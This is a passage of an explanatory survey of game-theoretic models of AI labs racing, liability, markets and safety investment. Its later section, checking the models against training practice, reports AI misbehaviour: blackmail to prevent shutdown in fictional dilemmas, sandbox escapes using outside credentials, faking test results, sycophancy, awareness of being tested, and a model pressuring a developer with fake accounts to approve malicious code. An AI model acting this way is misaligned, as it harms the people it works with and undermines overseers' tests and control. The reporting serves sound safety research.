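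### A stock of safety knowledge

Gan's racing model has three laboratories and a stock of safety knowledge, $S$ (not Tan's share). The two main equations are

$$\dot S = \sigma\,y(s), \qquad \text{hazard rate} = \left[h(F)+k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S}$$

A dot means the change per month. Capability $F$ runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at its end, and $s$ is the share of compute that goes to safety research. $h(F)$ is the danger of using a system of that capability, which continues during a pause, and $k(F)\,\dot F$ is the danger of moving to a more capable system. Safety knowledge reduces both.

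At the fixed safety share of 5 percent, $y$ is 1 and the stock grows by 0.086 a month. After 18 months of racing, it reaches 1.55, which cuts the hazard to 21 percent of what it would be with no safety knowledge. After 69 months under a common rule, it reaches 5.9, which cuts the hazard to 0.3 percent of that level. With these numbers, the extra knowledge lowers the risk far more than the longer exposure raises it.

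The common rule cuts the share of compute used for capability research from 50 percent to 0.06 percent. The takeoff period becomes only about four times as long, because the supply of compute doubles every six months and a slower laboratory therefore has far more compute at each stage. If the rule can delay the end of the takeoff period by no more than 12 months, the risk falls from 75 to 47 percent.

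Gan explains the difference in speed by asking how much danger an extra month of delay must remove before a laboratory accepts it. Under a common rule, the month must remove 0.25 percentage points of cumulative hazard (the hazard rate added up over the whole period), just enough to offset receiving profits later. A laboratory acting alone counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, so it requires three times as much, or 0.75 points. The chance of beating its rivals to the prize raises the requirement by another 7.5 points. Racing laboratories therefore settle at the speed where a month of delay would remove about 8.3 points.

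One laboratory therefore achieves little by holding back. If it cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, the other two lower theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls only to 57 percent.

### More safety spending or a slower race

The common rule alone lowers the risk from 75 to 5.8 percent. Gan compares these racing risks with a risk of 4.1 percent, which requires both the rule and a 25 percent safety share. With that share but no rule, the risk is 53.6 percent.

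Faster racing is only part of the reason. Safety research has diminishing returns in the model, so five times as much compute makes the stock of safety knowledge grow only 1.6 times as fast. If laboratories kept their research share at 50 percent, the risk would be about 46 percent, judging by Gan's results for more productive safety research. Instead, they raise that share to 75 percent, the maximum the safety share allows, which adds about 8 percentage points to the risk. An agreement to audit safety without restricting speed, such as the White House Accord of September 2026, would face the same limit in this model.

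Publishing capability research can also slow the race. If every laboratory published all its findings immediately, none could get ahead, so speed would no longer help any of them win the prize. Each laboratory's research would also move the shared frontier, so each would take the whole danger into account. Gan proves that they would then choose the same pace as under the common rule. Removing the contest for the prize without sharing the research would leave the risk at 12 percent.

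Real releases come late and leave out private work, and foreign rivals can use them too. The only catastrophe in the model is a loss of control over AI, so it omits the danger that someone might misuse published methods. The model helps explain why laboratories race, but it is a weak case for releasing everything.

Gan takes the 75 percent risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The same example gives a 40 percent risk under strict safety rules, which Gan uses to derive the speed of learning. Gan also assumes that racing laboratories spend 50 percent of their compute on capability research and sets the strength of the contest to produce that figure, so the model can't show that real laboratories race this fast. The common rule still reduces risk if the starting risk is 25 percent instead of 75, lowering it to 3.8 percent. But if the takeoff period lasts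 less than about 13 months, no strength of contest produces the assumed racing speed.

The fixed safety share may matter even more. Compute that serves customers earns the laboratories nothing in this model, so a laboratory free to choose would move it into safety research, as Gan acknowledges. If all three laboratories kept capability research at 50 percent and moved everything else into safety, the stock of safety knowledge would grow about twice as fast and the risk would be about 30 percent. This estimate is an inference from Gan's numbers, not a new equilibrium, since the laboratories would also reconsider their speed. It suggests that much of the 75 percent risk comes from fixing safety spending at a level the laboratories in the model would not choose.

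### Does safety knowledge grow with time or with capability?

In all of these models, waiting improves safety. That may be wrong if safety research needs more capable AI systems, because delaying AI development would then delay safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose racing in *Against racing to AGI*, but they give two reasons to think safety research does need such systems: results from weak systems may not carry over to stronger ones, and capable systems can do some of the research themselves.

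In the extreme case, safety knowledge depends only on capability. A pause then adds no safety knowledge, while existing systems remain dangerous. In Gan's model, this happens if safety research produces no knowledge. Every month of delay then adds risk, and even a common rule would not slow development.

A more plausible assumption is that capable systems make each month of safety research more productive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that speed is still harmful. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with the systems at each capability level, so they reach each later level knowing less. This holds if everything else stays the same, but the loss could be small if researchers learn most of what they can from a system in its first few months.

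The timing of a delay also matters. Suppose a year of safety research produces 1 unit of knowledge with early systems and 4 units with later ones, and a developer's lead over rivals allows four years of research in total. Two years at each stage produce 10 units, three early years and one late year produce 7, and one early year and three late years produce 13. An early pause that uses up a developer's lead can therefore reduce safety, even though waiting is useful in itself. Gan's equations allow the productivity of safety research to vary with capability, but his calibration keeps it constant and so can't show this effect.

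Some safety research is also worth little to a developer that can't slow down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example of tests for dangerous capabilities. A test that reveals a danger helps only if the developer can then hold the system back. The same spending on tests could therefore reduce risk far more in an industry that can pause than in one that can't.

### If firms paid for the knowledge themselves

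Neither Fudenberg and Koh nor Gan lets firms choose how fast safety improves, so the following is an inference from their models and the two-firm example.

In the table of invented values for *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, racing firms earn 0.435 whatever $g$ is. They have no reason to fund faster safety progress, because they would stay above the threshold and face the same hazard. Pacing firms would fund it, since the threshold sets their speed. The same industry could settle into racing with no safety research or into pacing with a lot of it. A small grant might achieve nothing, but one large enough to raise $g$ from 0.5 to above 0.7 would make pacing possible.

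The contrast is weaker if danger grows with the distance above the threshold. Suppose the hazard rises by 3 per unit of distance. Raising $g$ from 0.5 to 0.6 then increases the racing payoff from 0.398 to 0.411 and the pacing payoff from 0.400 to 0.417. Racing firms would also have a reason to fund safety research, because it would slow the growth of the danger they face.

How long the findings last also matters. Suppose the two firms that race every year face a performance cap of 2, a starting $A$ of 3 and a research cost of 1/200 per unit of $A$. Both can use all findings, each decides alone what to fund, and neither punishes the other for racing. They can do the research before the race, either once or at the start of every year. As in the single race, neither would fund it without the cap.

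| How long findings last | Total spending, share of one year's prize | Risk each year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No research | 0% | 17% | 84% |
| One year | 15% every year | 6% | 46% |
| For good | 60%, once | 1.6% | 15% |

Over ten years, firms whose findings go out of date spend more than twice as much in total as firms whose findings stay useful, and still face three times the risk. A modeller who treats safety knowledge as a permanent stock, as Gan does, assumes that methods developed for today's systems will also work on much more capable ones. If they don't, the model will underestimate the risk for any given amount of research.

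## Add customers who choose between products

In the two-firm example so far, one firm wins the whole prize. Most AI companies instead sell alongside competitors, and their customers can switch. A hospital buying software to summarize patient records wants a system that is capable and doesn't make up drug doses. A firm can therefore gain sales by making its product safer, an incentive that is missing from a race for a single prize.

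### Put buyers into the two-firm example

Let the two firms share a market worth 1 instead of racing for a prize of 1. As before, each chooses a performance $p$. The ratio $p/A$ is now the chance that a firm's product causes an accident that wipes out the firm's earnings. Buyers like performance and dislike accidents, so each firm's share of sales is proportional to the appeal of its product:

$$w_i = p_i\left(1-\frac{p_i}{A}\right)^{\gamma}, \qquad u_i = \frac{w_i}{w_i+w_j}\left(1-\frac{p_i}{A}\right)$$

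The exponent $\gamma$ is the weight buyers give to safety. At $\gamma = 0$ they consider only performance, and the example is the same as before. At $\gamma = 3$, a product that is 1 percent less likely to be safe has to perform about 3 percent better to keep its buyers.

Write $r$ for the risk $p/A$ and compare percentages as before. Because buyers dislike the added danger, 1 percent more performance now raises a product's appeal by only $1-\gamma r/(1-r)$ percent. About half of that rise becomes extra market share, which in equilibrium just offsets the extra accidents:

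$$\frac12\left(1-\frac{\gamma r}{1-r}\right)=\frac{r}{1-r} \quad\Rightarrow\quad r=\frac{1}{3+\gamma}$$

With $n$ firms, the risk is $1/\left(1+\gamma+\frac{n}{n-1}\right)$.

| Weight on safety, $\gamma$ | 2 firms | 3 firms | 10 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 40% | 47% |
| 1 | 25% | 29% | 32% |
| 3 | 17% | 18% | 20% |

When buyers care about safety, adding rivals still raises the risk, but the risk starts lower and rises less. Going from two firms to ten adds 14 percentage points when buyers ignore safety and 3 points when $\gamma = 3$.

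The table gives the risk per product, but in a market every firm's product is in use. If products fail independently and $\gamma = 3$, the chance that at least one causes an accident is 31 percent with two firms and 89 percent with ten. This combined risk is the relevant number if an accident would harm everybody, while the risk per product is relevant if it would harm only one firm's customers.

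The formula still doesn't include $A$, so buyers who care about safety lower the level of risk but don't stop firms from using better methods to go faster. Only a performance cap does that. With a cap of 2, firms reach the cap at $A = 6$ if their buyers ignore safety and at $A = 12$ if their buyers have $\gamma = 3$. Above $A = 12$, the two markets are equally risky because every firm sells at the cap.

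Buyers also change how much firms spend on safety research. If each firm buys its own $A$, keeps its findings and chooses research together with performance, total spending is 33 percent of the market's value at $\gamma = 0$, 38 percent at $\gamma = 1$ and 42 percent at $\gamma = 3$. Higher spending goes with lower risk here, whereas adding a rival to the original race raised both spending and risk. Without a cap, research that both firms can use still has no private payoff.

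That last result assumes that everyone buys from one firm or the other. Suppose instead that customers can also buy neither product, with $\gamma = 1$ and the appeal of not buying set to 1. When $A$ doubles from 3 to 6, each firm's share of potential customers rises from 28 to 35 percent and its expected payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.25, so each firm now has a reason to fund shared research. The risk per product falls from 30 to 28 percent, but more people use the products, so the share of all potential customers who suffer an accident rises from 16 to 20 percent.

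### Why a firm may choose to be less safe

The example treats all buyers alike and has no prices. With prices added, a firm can gain by offering less safety than its rival, even if safety costs nothing to provide.

Economists say that products differ in quality if every buyer would pick the same one at equal prices, and in variety if buyers would disagree. *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (Shaked and Sutton, 1982) analyzes an industry whose products differ in quality, as a game played in stages. In a simple game of this kind, two firms first choose a safety level between 0 and 1, at no cost, and then set prices. The amounts that buyers would pay for full safety are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If both firms choose full safety, they sell the same thing and undercut each other until neither earns anything. If one firm chooses full safety, its rival earns the most by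 choosing 4/7 of that level. Then 58 percent of buyers choose the safer product at a price of 0.25, 29 percent choose the other at 0.07, and the rest buy nothing.

The less safe firm earns only a seventh of what its rival earns, but that is better than zero. A modeller who assumes identical firms with identical products rules this outcome out. Because a firm can profit while being less safe than its rival, a low safety level at one company is weak evidence that safety is expensive.

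Competition works differently when products differ in variety rather than quality. Gabszewicz and Thisse (1986), in *On the Nature of Competition with Differentiated Products*, point out that the seller of a high-quality product has an absolute advantage over its competitor, and that competition in prices and products is not equally stable in the two cases. If some customers prefer one AI model for legal drafting and others prefer its rival for programming, each firm keeps many of its customers whatever the other does, so it gains less by speeding up. In the two-firm example, this resembles a contest that responds less to differences in appeal. If appeal is raised to the power of one half, the risk falls from 33 to 20 percent at $\gamma = 0$ and from 17 to 12.5 percent at $\gamma = 3$.

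### Who pays for an accident

In the models so far, an accident costs a firm only its earnings. Liability law can also make the firm compensate victims, and this liability interacts with both prices and research. *Product Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1995) studies this with a single seller. The firm does research by paying for trials, each of which produces a design with a random injury rate $\theta$. It can accept or reject each design, and it sets a price once it has accepted one. Safer designs cost more to manufacture. An injury causes a total loss $L$, which the law divides between the firm and the consumer.

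If buyers can see the injury rate, the firm's profit depends on the total loss, not on who bears it. Suppose each injury costs 10, a unit costs $2(1-\theta/2)$ to make, and the number of units demanded is 12 minus the sum of the price and the expected injury cost.

| Injury rate | Price if buyers bear the loss | Price if the firm bears it | Profit in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.45 | 7.45 | 20.7 |
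| 30% | 5.35 | 8.35 | 13.3 |

The more dangerous product has to be cheaper when buyers bear the loss, but it is more expensive when the firm bears it, because the price includes the expected compensation. The safer design earns the same extra profit in both cases, so the firm has the same reason to look for one.

This no longer holds if buyers cannot see the injury rate and must guess it from the price. Daughety and Reinganum find that products are then less safe on average. If the firm's liability per injury exceeds what it saves by making a riskier product, it does less research than it would with informed buyers and settles for a less safe design. It can show that its product is safe by selling a lot of it at a low price, since a firm with a dangerous product couldn't afford so many claims. But this signal costs money, especially when very dangerous products could also be on sale. The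 firm may therefore welcome a minimum safety standard that rules them out.

If the liability is smaller than the production saving, the firm keeps doing research until it finds a design that is *dangerous* enough, because a riskier design is cheaper to make and buyers can't tell. Research spending then lowers safety. Something similar could happen in AI if a company looked for ways to drop a costly check on each answer without customers noticing. The company would spend heavily on product design, and a model that counted this as safety investment would treat spending that lowers safety as if it raised it.

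In the two-firm example, liability can reduce risk as much as buyers' concern about safety does. If buyers ignore safety but a firm that causes an accident must pay damages equal to its sales, the risk falls from 33 to 17 percent, the same level as at $\gamma = 3$ without damages.

### Firms that build on another company's model

Many companies sell AI products built on a model they did not train. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider of a large language model and several competing firms that use it, such as travel agencies with a chatbot. The chatbot lowers an agency's costs, but if it gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty.

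The order of moves is as follows.

1. The provider decides how much data to gather for safety training.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The firms choose how much to produce, and the market sets their prices.

A firm's cost per unit, including accidents, is

$$a+\frac{b}{(k+n^{\rho})^{\beta}}$$

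where $k$ is the firm's own safety data and $n$ is the provider's. The exponent $\rho$ is below 1 because general data is less useful for a particular task than the firm's own. Accidents fall as a power law in the data. With $\beta = 0.5$, a firm needs four times as much data to halve the part of its accident costs that data can remove.

Safety data is a bought input, in the terms used for Jensen and colleagues' model, because nobody can change $\beta$ or $\rho$. But the provider's data resembles shared research, because one purchase helps every firm. Tsoy also assumes that more safety data never makes the model less useful. Firms therefore can't use the improvement to go faster, as they did in the two-firm example whenever $A$ rose, and can only sell more.

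Downstream firms gather more safety data than would maximize the industry's total profit. As in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, lower costs let a firm take sales from its rivals, which is no gain for the industry. Under Tsoy's formulas with $\beta = 0.5$, two firms whose products are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) aim for 21 percent more data than the amount that maximizes industry profit. Five firms with very similar products (0.9) aim for 2.6 times the profit-maximizing amount.

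This is "too much" only from shareholders' point of view. Tsoy also calculates the level that maximizes profit plus the benefit to consumers from what they buy. With two downstream firms, competition never pushes investment above that level, and with five it does so only when similarity exceeds about 0.59. This measure leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers directly. Safer products hurt fewer people per use, but they also sell more, as in the example where buyers could go without. Tsoy finds that the reduction in harm per use outweighs the increase in sales if more data can prevent most of the harm.

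Adding competitors can make AI products less safe. In the same model, going from two firms to five at a similarity of 0.5 lowers each firm's target by 22 percent and raises the preventable accident costs per unit by about 14 percent, because each firm sells less and so gains less from reducing accidents. Competing firms still invest more than the same number of firms would if they colluded. The provider, by contrast, invests more when it has more customers, because its data helps all of them at once. With enough customers, it may do all the safety training itself.

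The provider still tends to invest too little in safety because it earns money from safer models only through higher fees, and bargaining leaves part of the gain with the firms. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more safety, but each one bargains with the provider separately.

The provider's underinvestment lowers safety only when the provider sets the final level. As long as the firms add data of their own, they fill whatever gap the provider leaves. Suppose ten firms each aim for a total of 10, $\rho$ is 0.5, and a unit of data costs everyone 1. A provider that keeps half the gain through a subscription fee chooses $n = 6.25$, including the model's baseline safety of 1, while 25 would be best for the industry. Total spending is about 80 at the provider's choice and 74 at the industry's. Safety is the same in both cases, but the provider's choice wastes money because ten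 firms duplicate work that one could have done.

Shifting part of the firms' existing liability to the provider changes neither investment nor profits, because the provider recovers the cost through its fees. Adding new liability usually raises investment, but it also makes the whole business less profitable, which can lower investment if much of the harm can't be prevented with more data.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk and considers only smaller errors that become rarer with more data. The derivation also assumes that accident costs are small relative to the firms' margins and that the language model doesn't let one firm drive the others out. The result is therefore a reason to expect travel agencies to fix their chatbots, but it doesn't support the claim that markets will prevent a disaster that kills people who aren't customers.

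### Why a weak safety rule backfires in one model but not in another

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard never lowers safety, although a very strict one may make firms give up the technology. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, finds that a weak standard can lower it. In the simplest version of their model, the general-purpose developer and a single specialist invest only in safety, one after the other. Revenue rises with the final level of safety, and the two firms agree in advance how to split that revenue. Each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

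With an equal revenue split and every cost and revenue parameter set to 1, the developer and the specialist each add 0.25 to safety without regulation. Final safety is 0.5, and each earns 0.1875. If a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, safety falls to that level because the developer stops investing. The specialist must then add all 0.49 itself, which leaves it a profit of 0.005, just enough to stay in business, while the developer's profit rises to 0.245.

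With these numbers, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, and the lowest ones reduce safety the most, because safety falls to the floor. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor backfires however the two split the revenue, as long as both get a share. They also solved 49,686 versions of a game in which the players choose performance as well as safety, and found that floors just below the unregulated level can backfire there too.

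Regulating both players can have the opposite effect. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, safety doubles and each earns 0.25 instead of 0.1875. Both would have preferred this outcome without the rule, but neither could rely on the other. The specialist moves last and would have added only 0.25, whatever it had promised.

Tsoy attributes the difference between the two models to Laufer and colleagues' quadratic costs and to the absence of downstream competition and bargaining after the investment. The equations suggest that competition matters least and that two other assumptions account for most of the difference.

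One difference between the models is how the downstream firm reacts to a less safe starting model. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the specialist adds 0.25 to safety whatever it receives, so without a floor the developer loses revenue if it does less safety work. The floor removes that loss because the specialist must make up the difference. In Tsoy's model, firms always make up any shortfall from their own safety target, so a floor below that target changes nothing.

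The other difference is when the players agree on how to split the money. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the split is fixed before anyone invests, so the developer can leave the work to the specialist and still keep its full share. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests first and bargains afterwards. If it invests less, its customers face higher costs and will accept only a lower fee.

A regulator could look for evidence on whether customers would do more safety training of their own, and could get a lower price, if a provider weakened the safety training of its base model. If so, a weak rule for downstream firms is probably harmless, though it may also achieve nothing. If customers have long contracts and add a standard set of filters to whatever they receive, Laufer and colleagues' warning is more relevant. Putting some of the requirement on the provider is safer, because the provider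 then cannot cut its own effort to zero.

### Launching early and waiting for a rival to go first

Customers also affect when firms launch their products. In the deployment model by Choi and colleagues, two firms can each launch now or test first. A firm that launches before its rival keeps a larger share of the market, because customers find it hard to switch and the firm can improve its product with data from their use. If a system turns out to be unsafe, the firm withdraws it and pays for any harm for which the firm is liable.

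The outcome depends on whether the two systems share flaws, as they may if both firms adapt the same underlying model. In this example, each system has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe. A safe system earns 1 per period if it has the whole market, and an unsafe one costs its maker 1. Tests are perfectly accurate, and the first firm to launch keeps 90 percent of the market if both systems are safe. The table shows one firm's expected payoff over both periods.

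| Flaws in the two systems | Both wait | Only this firm launches early | Only the rival launches early | Both launch early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.349 | 0.330 | 0.268 | 0.299 |
| Identical | 0.225 | 0.305 | 0.045 | 0.175 |

When the two firms' products have identical flaws, each firm does better by launching early whatever its rival does, so both launch, although both would earn more if both waited. When the flaws are unrelated, each firm prefers to make the same choice as its rival. Choi and colleagues call this second case a race driven by the fear of missing out.

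Identical flaws make the race worse because a firm with a safe system then knows that its rival's system is safe too. Both firms will be selling later, so having been first matters more. If the flaws are unrelated, the rival may well drop out on its own.

Nobody in this model pays to make a system safer, but with identical flaws, the chance of a disaster is 55 percent if both launch early and zero if both wait for the perfect test. A model of safety budgets would leave out this effect of launch timing.

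When tests are poor, firms may wait too long instead. Suppose the flaws are identical, each system has a 60 percent chance of being unsafe, tests catch three quarters of unsafe systems, and the first to launch keeps only 60 percent of the market. A launch by either firm would reveal whether both systems are safe, but each firm would rather let the other take the risk of launching. If the rival launches, waiting earns 0.16 and launching too earns 0.10. If the rival waits, waiting earns 0.07 and launching alone earns 0.04. So both wait and earn 0.14 in total, when they could have earned 0.20.

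Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry because they judge it by the firms' joint profit. It may be good for everyone else. An early launch has a 60 percent chance of leading to a disaster, compared with 26 percent if the firm tests first. They show that if the harm to society is large enough and the future doesn't count for much more than the present, it is best for nobody to launch early. In that case, the public is safer when firms hold back to free-ride on a rival's launch.

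Choi and colleagues also derive how much of the harm a single firm should pay for. If a safe system gives consumers benefits worth $C$ times the firm's profit and an unsafe one does harm $D$, the right liability is $D/(1+C)$. When consumers gain as much as the firm does, the firm should pay for half the harm, because it ignores half the benefit of launching and full liability would hold it back too much. With two firms, this rule aligns their joint interest with society's, but each can still gain by launching first. Choi and colleagues therefore suggest reducing the first mover's advantage and the similarity between systems, for instance by supporting openly available models and academic research, and regulating launches directly where that isn't enough.

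Buyers who care about safety do not necessarily slow this race. A product sold for a year without an accident has a safety record that a new product lacks. Choi and colleagues note that the first mover's larger share can be read as a premium for proven safety. If so, cautious customers would reward the firm that took the risk of launching first.

A compulsory waiting period could also make matters worse. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary paper, assumes that a firm must stop improving its system once it submits it for review. Firms then submit earlier to keep their place in the queue and sell less finished systems. A minimum quality standard avoids the problem because an early submission would fail. The waiting-period result depends on the ban on improvements, and a regulator could allow safety fixes during the review.

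### When buyers' choices make AI safer

The market argument for safety works when buyers can see the risk and would suffer from it themselves. In the two-firm example, a buyer with $\gamma = 3$ prefers a product with a 25 percent risk, because a safer one performs too poorly. The two firms offer 17 percent, since they also want to protect their own earnings. Adding a third firm raises the risk to 18 percent, which is closer to what buyers want, so the increase is hardly a market failure if nobody else is at risk.

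The argument weakens quickly when buyers know less. If they believe that every product is half as risky as it really is, the risk rises from 17 to 23 percent. If they cannot tell one firm's product from another's, the risk returns to 33 percent however much they care about safety, because no firm can win customers by being safer. Whether anyone can measure the safety of a trained AI model well enough to compare products therefore matters as much as buyers' preferences.

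Even perfect information does not help when the harm falls on people other than the buyer. A company that buys a model to write advertising is no more exposed than its neighbours to the chance that a stranger uses the same model to build a weapon, so $\gamma$ is close to zero for that risk. Liability could take the place of buyers' concern, but a firm can't pay more than it owns. In the example, if an accident does harm to outsiders worth 99 times the firm's sales, full liability would bring the risk down to 0.3 percent. If the firm can pay only 4 times its sales before it goes bankrupt, the risk is 6.7 percent. Daughety and Reinganum's analysis assumes that the firm can always pay, so it leaves this problem out.

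A single product usually carries both kinds of risk, and progress on one can make the other worse. Suppose buyers have $\gamma = 3$ and face a risk of $p/A$, while outsiders face a separate risk of $p/20$ that neither buyers nor firms take into account. With $A = 6$, the firms choose $p = 1$, so the risk is 17 percent for buyers and 5 percent for outsiders. If the firms then raise $A$ to 12 by developing better methods against the errors that customers complain about, they choose $p = 2$. The risk to buyers stays at 17 percent, but the risk to outsiders doubles to 10 percent. A modeller who represents both risks with a single $A$ would miss this increase.

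## Check the model against how AI systems are trained

In most of the models above, a firm chooses its level of safety directly. Developers have less direct control over AI systems. They train a language model by adjusting billions of the model's internal numbers until its outputs score well on a large set of examples and tasks. The developer chooses the examples, the scoring and the tests, but nobody can fully predict how the system will behave as a result. Choi and colleagues mention that the firm may reward an imperfect stand-in for what it wants, or that the system may learn a different goal from the one the firm rewarded.

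The same safety training can produce different behaviour in different systems. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a written statement of how a model should behave, then gave them alignment training, which teaches a model to act as its developer intends. Models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which statement the documents discussed. A firm's spending on safety training therefore doesn't determine how much safety it gets.

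### Firms may not know how safe their systems are

In the two-firm example, each firm knows its own $A$ exactly, but a real developer has to estimate it from tests, and a system can pass a test and still be unsafe in situations the test didn't cover.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give an example from Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They put the company's model Claude Sonnet 4 into fictional dilemmas in which it could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to prevent its shutdown. It misbehaved in 22 percent of cases. Training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaves well lowered the rate to 15 percent. When the answers were better and also explained the ethical reasoning, the rate fell to 3 percent, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1 percent. But training on dilemmas this similar to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in broader audits.

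Another dataset showed an AI advising users on ethical dilemmas they faced. Trained on 3 million tokens (word fragments) of this data, the model did as well on the original test as it had with 85 million tokens of test-like data, and it did better in the broader audit. A firm that looked only at that test would think the two methods equally good.

In the two-firm example, suppose research doubles the $A$ that both firms measure, but only part of the gain is real. Measured $A$ rises from 3 to 6 without a performance cap, and from 6 to 12 with a cap of 2. The risk before the research is 33 percent in both cases.

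| Share of the measured gain that is real | Risk without a cap | Risk with a cap |
|---|---|---|
| All | 33% | 17% |
| Half | 44% | 22% |
| None | 67% | 33% |

Without a cap, overrated research raises the risk, as in the earlier example of mistaken beliefs. At the cap, firms can't speed up, so even a partly real gain helps. In the version where firms buy research privately, predicted spending stays the same because they buy based on what they think the research achieves.

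Errors can raise the risk even when they cancel out on average. Suppose the true $A$ is 3 for both firms, but one believes its own is 6 and the other believes its own is 2. The first firm thinks performance is half as dangerous as it is, and the second thinks it is one and a half times as dangerous. The first firm chooses a performance of about 1.53 and the second about 0.79, and the total risk is 43 percent instead of 33. The first firm is also more likely to win because its performance is higher.

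Tests are harder to interpret when a system suspects it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects figures from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of audit transcripts, tools that read the model's internal states linked an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made. The figure was 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

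Test results have improved sharply. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment models are supposed to stay inside. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. Some of this improvement could come from the models recognizing that they were being tested.

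Testing before release can miss severe misalignment. In July 2026, while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Mythos 5's hacking skills, the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe. Newer models have behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the models are aware of being tested.

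Test awareness doesn't always make a system look safer than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is looking for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use, so the scores were useful for comparing models. A firm whose tests understate its $A$ will be more careful than the game-theoretic model predicts.

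The assumption that firms know how safe their own systems are therefore probably makes predicted risk too low, though by an unknown amount. This error may also be growing. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

### Safety and performance often come from the same training

Many models give safety and performance separate budgets. Jensen and colleagues' model, for example, treats them as two separate uses of compute. This separation is doubtful if a more capable system is automatically safer, or if one kind of training improves both.

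In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked how closely safety scores follow general capability. They ranked chat models by a capability score based on 12 standard tests, then compared that ranking with the models' rankings on safety tests. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Safety test | Correlation with capability |
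|---|---|
| Recognizing everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Equal treatment of groups in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 0.33 |
| Not harming others to win text adventures (MACHIAVELLI) | −0.50 |
| Not telling users what they want to hear (sycophancy) | −0.67 |

A developer could improve its scores in the first two rows just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues call it safetywashing when a firm presents such a gain as progress on safety. The last two rows measure what a model tends to do rather than what it knows, and more capable models did worse on them.

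Later studies of behaviour have found no consistent relationship between capability and safety. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of model quality. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Models that knew more tended to be better at completing tasks (correlation 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). They were hardly better at resisting jailbreaks (0.08), which are prompts that try to get around a model's safety training. In a larger group of about 40 models, the correlation was −0.16 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and 0.34 for resisting jailbreaks.

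Small samples make these correlations very unreliable. Wang and colleagues at first found a strong trade-off between two safety tests across seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but it disappeared with 18 models (0.02). *ELBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI used in education, reports a correlation of −0.35 between safety and general capability, but it covers only nine models, so this could easily be chance.

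Even a reliable correlation between capability and safety across models would not measure the trade-off one firm faces. A rich developer may spend heavily on both, so its models would do well on both even if each safety improvement made them less capable. A modeller needs to know how one system's capability changes when its developer makes it safer.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, come closer to measuring this. They trained five small open models against ten kinds of misbehaviour, one kind at a time, and tested the models before and after. Knowledge scores stayed the same or rose in eight cases out of ten. Scores for following detailed instructions fell in all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each fall was within the margin of error, but the consistent pattern suggests that the training does weaken instruction-following.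 The trade-off therefore depends on which part of performance customers care about.

Some training clearly serves both goals. Reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, for instance by faking a test result, is bad for safety and useless to customers, so a firm has commercial reasons to fix it even if no law requires it. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the security company Gray Swan found rates of such behaviour ranging from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

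Joint benefits raise predicted safety spending without necessarily lowering risk. In one version of the two-firm example, each firm pays for its own research and keeps the findings. If each firm recovers half the cost through a better product, regardless of what its rival does, it doubles its $A$, and its gross spending rises from one sixth to one third of the prize. Both firms also double their performance, so the risk stays at 33 percent. If performance were capped, the extra research would lower the risk.

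In Jensen and colleagues' model, $\theta$ would be negative for properties that improve with capability and positive for those that get worse. Cheaper computing could then reduce everyday mistakes while making AI systems more likely to flatter or manipulate users, and a single safety variable can't show both effects.

### The trade-off can jump

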